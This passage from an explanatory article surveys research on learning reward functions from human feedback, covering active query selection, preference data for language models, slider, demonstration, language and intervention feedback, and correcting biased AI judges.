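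When Zhou and Biyik used the learned reward models to train simulated robots, all the methods led to similar performance, so the better predictions didn't produce better behaviour. When they tried real labels from crowdsourced annotators, every method fitted the labels poorly, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators wanted different things, which a belief with a single peak can't represent. That is plausible, but shared mistakes could also have contributed.

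### Does it work for language models?

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early attempt at active learning, by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in 2022, found no benefit over random selection. They used a criterion called BALD, which is another name for information gain.

Melo and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. Uncertainty estimates are poor for large neural networks, and the criterion scores questions one at a time, while language-model developers need large batches. When they ran BALD, only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct. Their own method adds a bonus for prompts unlike those it has already chosen, judging similarity by the language model's internal representation of the text.

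They tested it on human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. Their method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same predictive accuracy, while BALD again showed no benefit. When they tested the resulting reward models on summaries of news articles, which were absent from the training data, their method needed 68% fewer labels, and BALD helped somewhat too. The reduction on Reddit posts was 31–33% for language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters, which suggests that it does not depend much on model size.

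This result is encouraging, especially since the labels came from people. But the pool of about 93,000 comparisons contained only around 14,000 distinct prompts, which favours a method that avoids repetition. A developer collecting new data could get part of the benefit by asking about each prompt only once. Melo and colleagues also measured only how well the reward model predicted people's choices, and did not use it to train a chatbot.

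Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, turned to a much older idea from statistics, D-optimal design. If *p* is the predicted probability that A wins, and φ stands for the features that the reward model computes just before its final layer, each comparison contributes

*p*(1 − *p*) × (φ(A) − φ(B))(φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ

The method adds up these matrices and picks the batch whose total has the largest determinant. As in Bıyık's batches, the determinant favours variety. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) favours close comparisons, because it is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.05 when *p* is 95%. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

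In experiments on three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, D-optimal methods were the best and most stable of the eight selection methods compared. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped. The labels came from existing reward models rather than people, which matters for the finding that learning was usually more efficient when the two answers in a pair came from different prompts. A reward model can score any answer to any prompt, but a person might struggle to compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as a recipe and an apology.

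Both methods choose data for a separate reward model, whereas Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, choose it for the language model itself. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats a language model's own probabilities as an implicit reward and so trains the model directly on comparisons. It looks for pairs that would push the model's parameters in directions that earlier data has not covered. Longer answers tend to produce smaller pushes, so the method rescales the pushes to avoid favouring short answers. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier selection methods across several models and datasets. The best data for one model may not be the best for another, so savings measured on one model may not carry over.

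### Close calls or easy questions?

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for asking about near-ties, which looks like the opposite of Bıyık's advice. They want the reward model to predict the better answer in every pair, so if it is already clear that A is better, there is no need to learn by how much. Their simpler method scores each pair by the uncertainty in the estimated difference between the answers, minus the size of that difference.

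They prove that this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In their example, *d* independent pairs all have a clear winner except one, where the difference is only ε. A standard method that reduces uncertainty everywhere needs on the order of *d*/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also report better efficiency than existing methods on real preference data.

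The conflict is smaller than it seems. A system may predict 50% because its candidate reward functions disagree, or because they all agree that the options are equally good. Choosing questions by information gain also favours the first kind of pair and rules out only the second. The actual disagreement is about pairs that the person considers nearly tied. If A is better by 0.1 and β = 1, the person picks A only 52.5% of the time, and a single answer provides about 0.002 bits. Zhao and Jun would keep asking about such a pair until the winner was clear, because they want a reward model to capture fine differences in quality.

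For most purposes, Bıyık's approach seems the better default. When two options are nearly tied, choosing the worse one does little harm by definition, but finding out which is better takes hundreds of answers. A slight bias that annotators share, such as a preference for longer responses, can also most easily decide the result when the options are this close.

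## What richer kinds of feedback add

A comparison records which option a person prefers, but not by how much. That is why action A beat action B in the survey's example, although B would have come first if the evaluators had given numerical ratings and these had been averaged. Casper and colleagues conclude that comparisons favour behaviour with high median performance over behaviour with high average performance.

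### Why perfect comparisons can still fall short

The evaluators in that example overlook B's value, but better evaluators are not always enough. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, even assuming an unlimited supply of comparisons from a judge who never makes a mistake.

In their simplified picture, a language model learns a set of strategies before it gets any feedback, and training on feedback only changes which strategy it uses for which question. The model can't tell all the questions apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them.

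Suppose a model can either answer directly or check its work as it goes, and can't predict which of three questions is hard. Direct answers are worth 10, 10 and 0, or 20 in total, while checked answers are worth 9 each, or 27 in total. A judge comparing the two answers to each question prefers the direct one twice, although checking is better overall. If the third direct answer were worth 8 instead of 0, the judge's choices would be the same, but direct answers would be better overall, by 28 to 27. No learning method can distinguish these two cases from comparisons alone.

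Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that for any pretrained model and any method of learning from comparisons, there are some values for which the best achievable model beats the learned one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. They show that the problem remains even when the judge's errors follow a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores, although random errors can reveal how strong a preference is.

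This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often such values occur in practice. But the mechanism is plausible. A judge who sees a model recheck a correct answer may mark it down for wasting time, even if the same habit prevents serious errors elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why RLHF has improved instruction-following and safety more than reasoning.

Bıyık's usual argument for richer feedback is that comparisons are slow. This result gives a stronger reason, since in some cases no number of comparisons is enough.

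### The price of a richer answer

Casper and colleagues describe a different trade-off for each kind of feedback. Numerical ratings show how much better one answer is, but rating takes more thought than comparing, and people use the scale differently. Sorting examples into categories is easy, but the right category may be missing. Corrections depend on the skill of the person making them. Language can convey a lot, but people speak imprecisely, and usage varies between cultures.

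Each kind of feedback also needs its own model of how people produce it, such as the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons. A richer answer changes the system's belief more, so a mistake in that model can do more damage.

### Strength of preference

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people move a slider between two trajectories. Its position runs from −1, a strong preference for B, to 1, a strong preference for A. They model it as

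position = [R(A) − R(B)] / (α × largest possible difference in reward)

cut off at −1 and 1, with bell-curve noise added. The parameter α describes how readily a person pushes the slider to the end, and the system learns it together with the reward weights *w*. Without noise, choosing A only rules out the candidates for *w* that rate B higher. For a given α, a slider position of 0.5 also rules out every candidate that gets the size of the difference wrong.

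In simulated driving, 20 slider answers produced weights with a similarity of 0.86 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Choices that included an "about equal" option reached 0.77. Both methods picked questions by information gain. With random questions, the scores were 0.75 and 0.64, so the slider helped about as much as choosing the questions well.

The results with people were less clear. In two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, people taught a Fetch robot how to serve a drink. Ten slider answers predicted their later slider answers better than ten choices did. But participants did not rate the resulting behaviour significantly higher or find the slider more expressive, and they found choices slightly easier.

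Part of the reason may be that people place a slider imprecisely. This slider had 21 positions, so one answer could convey at most 4.4 bits. Wilde and colleagues used pilot trials to set the standard deviation of the noise at 0.35, more than a sixth of the slider's length. If every strength of preference is equally likely, an answer that noisy conveys about 0.9 bits, compared with about 0.55 bits for a plain choice with the same noise. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that the high noise may mean their model of the user is wrong.

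A slider could also solve the problem of the three questions, because the judge would mark two slight preferences and one strong one. That works only if "strong" means the same amount on every question.

### One demonstration, then comparisons

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use a demonstration to form a rough belief about *w* and comparisons to refine it. They treat a demonstration as a choice from everything the robot could have done:

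P(demonstration | *w*) ∝ exp(β_D × R(demonstration))

Bıyık and his coauthors usually set β_D, which controls how much the system trusts a demonstration, to only 0.02, so a clumsy demonstration influences the system's belief about what the person wants but doesn't determine it. They also prove that the demonstration should come before the questions, because the system can't control what the person demonstrates but can choose better questions after seeing it.

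In simulations, one demonstration and 10 comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for a lunar lander and 20 for a robot arm. But with the arm, which is hard to steer, starting from three demonstrations was worse than starting from one, because the poor demonstrations made the system more confident in the wrong weights.

Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch robot in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The two methods had worked about equally well in simulation, but participants said the real robot did the task better when trained with the mix, and they would rather use that method again. Some robots trained only on demonstrations gave so much weight to avoiding an obstacle that they never reached for the goal.

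But participants did not find the mixture significantly easier to use. The system took about 45 seconds to generate each question, which added up to more than 11 minutes of waiting. It also chose questions by volume removal, which tends to produce confusing pairs. Bıyık's later methods for choosing questions should reduce both problems.

In HAND, a newer approach, a person does the task by hand in front of a camera instead of steering the robot. The system then finds similar movements in the robot's stored data and trains on them. Bıyık reports in the AAAI article that these demonstrations are about five times faster to collect than steered ones.

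### Corrections in words

Someone who watches a robot arm pass too high over a table can say "move lower". Bıyık's group introduced a way to learn reward functions from such remarks in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), and believed it was the first to do so. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a way to choose which trajectory to show the person.

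The system first has to learn what the phrases mean. Its training data consists of pairs of trajectories, each with a phrase describing how the second differs from the first. The phrase describes the difference without saying which trajectory is better. One neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model turns each phrase into a list of the same length, ψ. Training minimises

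−log sigmoid(ψ · (φ_second − φ_first))

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the phrase points in the same direction as the change it describes. After training, adding ψ for "move lower" to φ for the current trajectory gives the position of an imaginary trajectory that is the same but lower.

Suppose this shared space has only two directions, "lower" and "faster". The robot's trajectory is at (0, 0), and the person says "move lower", which points to (1, 0). The system infers several comparisons from this one remark:

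- The imaginary trajectory at (1, 0) is better than the one the person saw.
- It is also better than the trajectories that other remarks would have produced, such as (0, 1) for "move faster" or (−1, 0) for "move higher".

If the person's reward is 2 for each unit lower and 1 for each unit faster, the Bradley-Terry model gives these comparisons probabilities of 88%, 73% and 98%. The system trains its reward model to make all three likely, so it learns from the remark both what the person wants changed and that this change matters more than others. It can't separate the effect of height from that of speed using one choice between two trajectories that differ in both.

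The second kind of comparison assumes that people mention what would help most, but they might instead mention whatever is easiest to notice or put into words. In simulation, the system learned best when it used both kinds, but the simulated people tended to mention the features that mattered most to them.

Ten people tested the method on a real robot that had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each gave 20 remarks and made 20 comparisons. Their average survey score was 23.9% higher for language, and they gave significantly higher ratings to the behaviour it produced as training went on. They also spent 11.3% less time on each question with language, even though they had to type, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine of the ten were satisfied with the time language took, but only one was satisfied with the time comparisons took. However, eight found comparisons convenient,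 while only six found language convenient.

In the AAAI article, Bıyık describes language feedback as "almost 2×" faster than comparisons in wall-clock time. An 11.3% time saving per question is too small to explain that figure, so most of the difference would have to come from needing fewer questions.

In a further study with ten people, choosing which trajectory to show raised survey scores by 8.31%, but the improvement in the learned behaviour was not statistically significant. Each person saw 20 of only 32 available trajectories, so random selection would have picked many of the same ones.

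Teaching the system the phrases takes a lot of work. For the spoon task, the researchers collected 321 trajectories and 496 sentences covering just three features: speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that the system is limited to objects from that first stage. It would also struggle with "be careful around that stove", which doesn't specify what should change.

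### Interventions and the decision not to intervene

A person supervising a robot may take over the controls when it is about to make a mistake. Most earlier methods learned only from what the person did next, or treated every takeover as the same penalty. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also learns from the moments when the person could have taken over but didn't.

They assume that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, since they have to decide before they see the robot's action. If Q is the total future reward that an action leads to, the probability of intervening is

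P(intervene) = Φ(Q(own action) − Q(expected robot action) − *c*)

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve, and *c* is the effort of taking over. The full model averages this over the actions the person might have in mind.

Suppose a robot arm is moving quickly towards a jar and *c* is 1. If the jar is glass, the person's own action might be worth 3 more than the robot's, so they intervene with probability Φ(2), or 98%. If it is plastic, the difference might be only 0.5, so the probability is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. A robot that doesn't know how bad a collision would be can learn from the person's inaction, which is 30 times as likely with the plastic jar as with the glass one (69% against 2.3%).

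Korkmaz and Bıyık use these probabilities to change the robot's policy directly. If people choose actions by the exponential formula, the difference in Q between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities, so the system doesn't need a separate reward model. It trains one network for the policy and another for what the person expects the robot to do. Half of the training loss measures how well the two networks predict when the person intervenes, and the other half measures how well the policy predicts what the person then does.

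They tested this on a robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The robot reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three attempts each, while the methods they compared it with barely improved. Twelve supervised attempts is very few, but the robot started with a policy already trained on 120 human-collected trajectories. That policy could not yet do the task. In a separate study, ten people intervened about 30–40% of the time. The model was better at predicting when they would intervene than an ordinary neural network or a rule that always predicted no intervention.

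The simulations are weaker evidence because the simulated people used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene. Real people may wait to see whether the robot recovers, which the formula doesn't account for, or may misjudge what the robot is about to do.

The designer also has to set *c*, and a tired or distracted person may need a stronger reason to intervene. If *c* is really 3, the person leaves the robot alone half the time even when the jar is glass. A robot that assumes *c* is 1 would treat the lack of intervention as strong evidence that its behaviour is safe.

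A robot can learn which parts of a scene matter by tracking a person's gaze. Bıyık reports that this improved the data-efficiency of imitation learning by more than 25% without extra effort from the person.

### Words as feedback for language models

In a 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet used methods that infer rewards from language to train large language models. Developers had already trained such models on written feedback, but without a reward model, so those methods fall outside the survey's definition of RLHF. In work from 2024 and 2025, researchers also trained language models on feedback that occurs naturally in users' conversations.

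Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, come closer to Bıyık's approach. Two options usually differ in many ways, so a choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. To address this, they use a language model to list possible reasons for choosing each option and group them into a few dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The system then finds the direction in its numerical representation that corresponds to each dimension.

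After each choice, people see what the system has inferred, for example that they like emotional depth and are indifferent to humour. They keep or remove each inference in one version, and correct it on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love" in the other. The system uses their corrections as a prior when it fits a Bradley-Terry model to their choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, with 20 choices each. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on choices the system had not seen.

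| Change to the method | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding keep-or-remove corrections | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adding five-point corrections | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Most of the improvement came from finding sensible dimensions, which required no extra work from the participants. Their corrections helped most when the system had only a few choices to learn from. With films, people preferred the summaries based on their keep-or-remove corrections, even though the corrections didn't make the predictions more accurate. So a user's approval of how a system describes their tastes is weak evidence that the description is right.

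Wojtowicz and colleagues also ran the first stage on chatbot answers and found 15 dimensions, including conciseness and clarity. These accounted for 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas. The researchers did not test the dimensions with people or use them to train a chatbot, so the experiments support the method more for learning a person's tastes than for training a language model.

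### Letting an AI model give the feedback

Developers can also reduce the burden on people by asking an AI model for feedback instead. Bıyık co-developed RL-VLM-F, in which a model trained on images and text compares a robot's behaviours. In the AAAI article, he notes that such models learned mainly from data about people, so they have to generalise to robots.

For language models, AI judges are cheap but biased. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these judges favour longer answers, answers listed first and answers from models like themselves. Casper and colleagues collected three earlier experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time.

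Adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels doesn't fix this. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 comparisons, while people pick it in 55% of another 1,000. Pooling the labels gives 69.9%. Xia and colleagues instead have the AI judge also label the 1,000 comparisons that people labeled. If it again picks the longer answer 70% of the time, its bias is 15 points, and subtracting that from the 70% in the large set gives 55%.

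Their method applies the same correction to the training loss:

corrected loss = loss on AI labels − average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The average covers the comparisons that both have labelled and is weighted to account for differences between the answers in the two sets. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, they report results close to those from training on human labels alone.

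This correction gets more out of human feedback, but it assumes that human choices are right. If annotators share a preference for evasive answers, the language model will learn that preference too. The labels are still comparisons, so even a perfect correction can't recover how strongly people prefer one answer to another.
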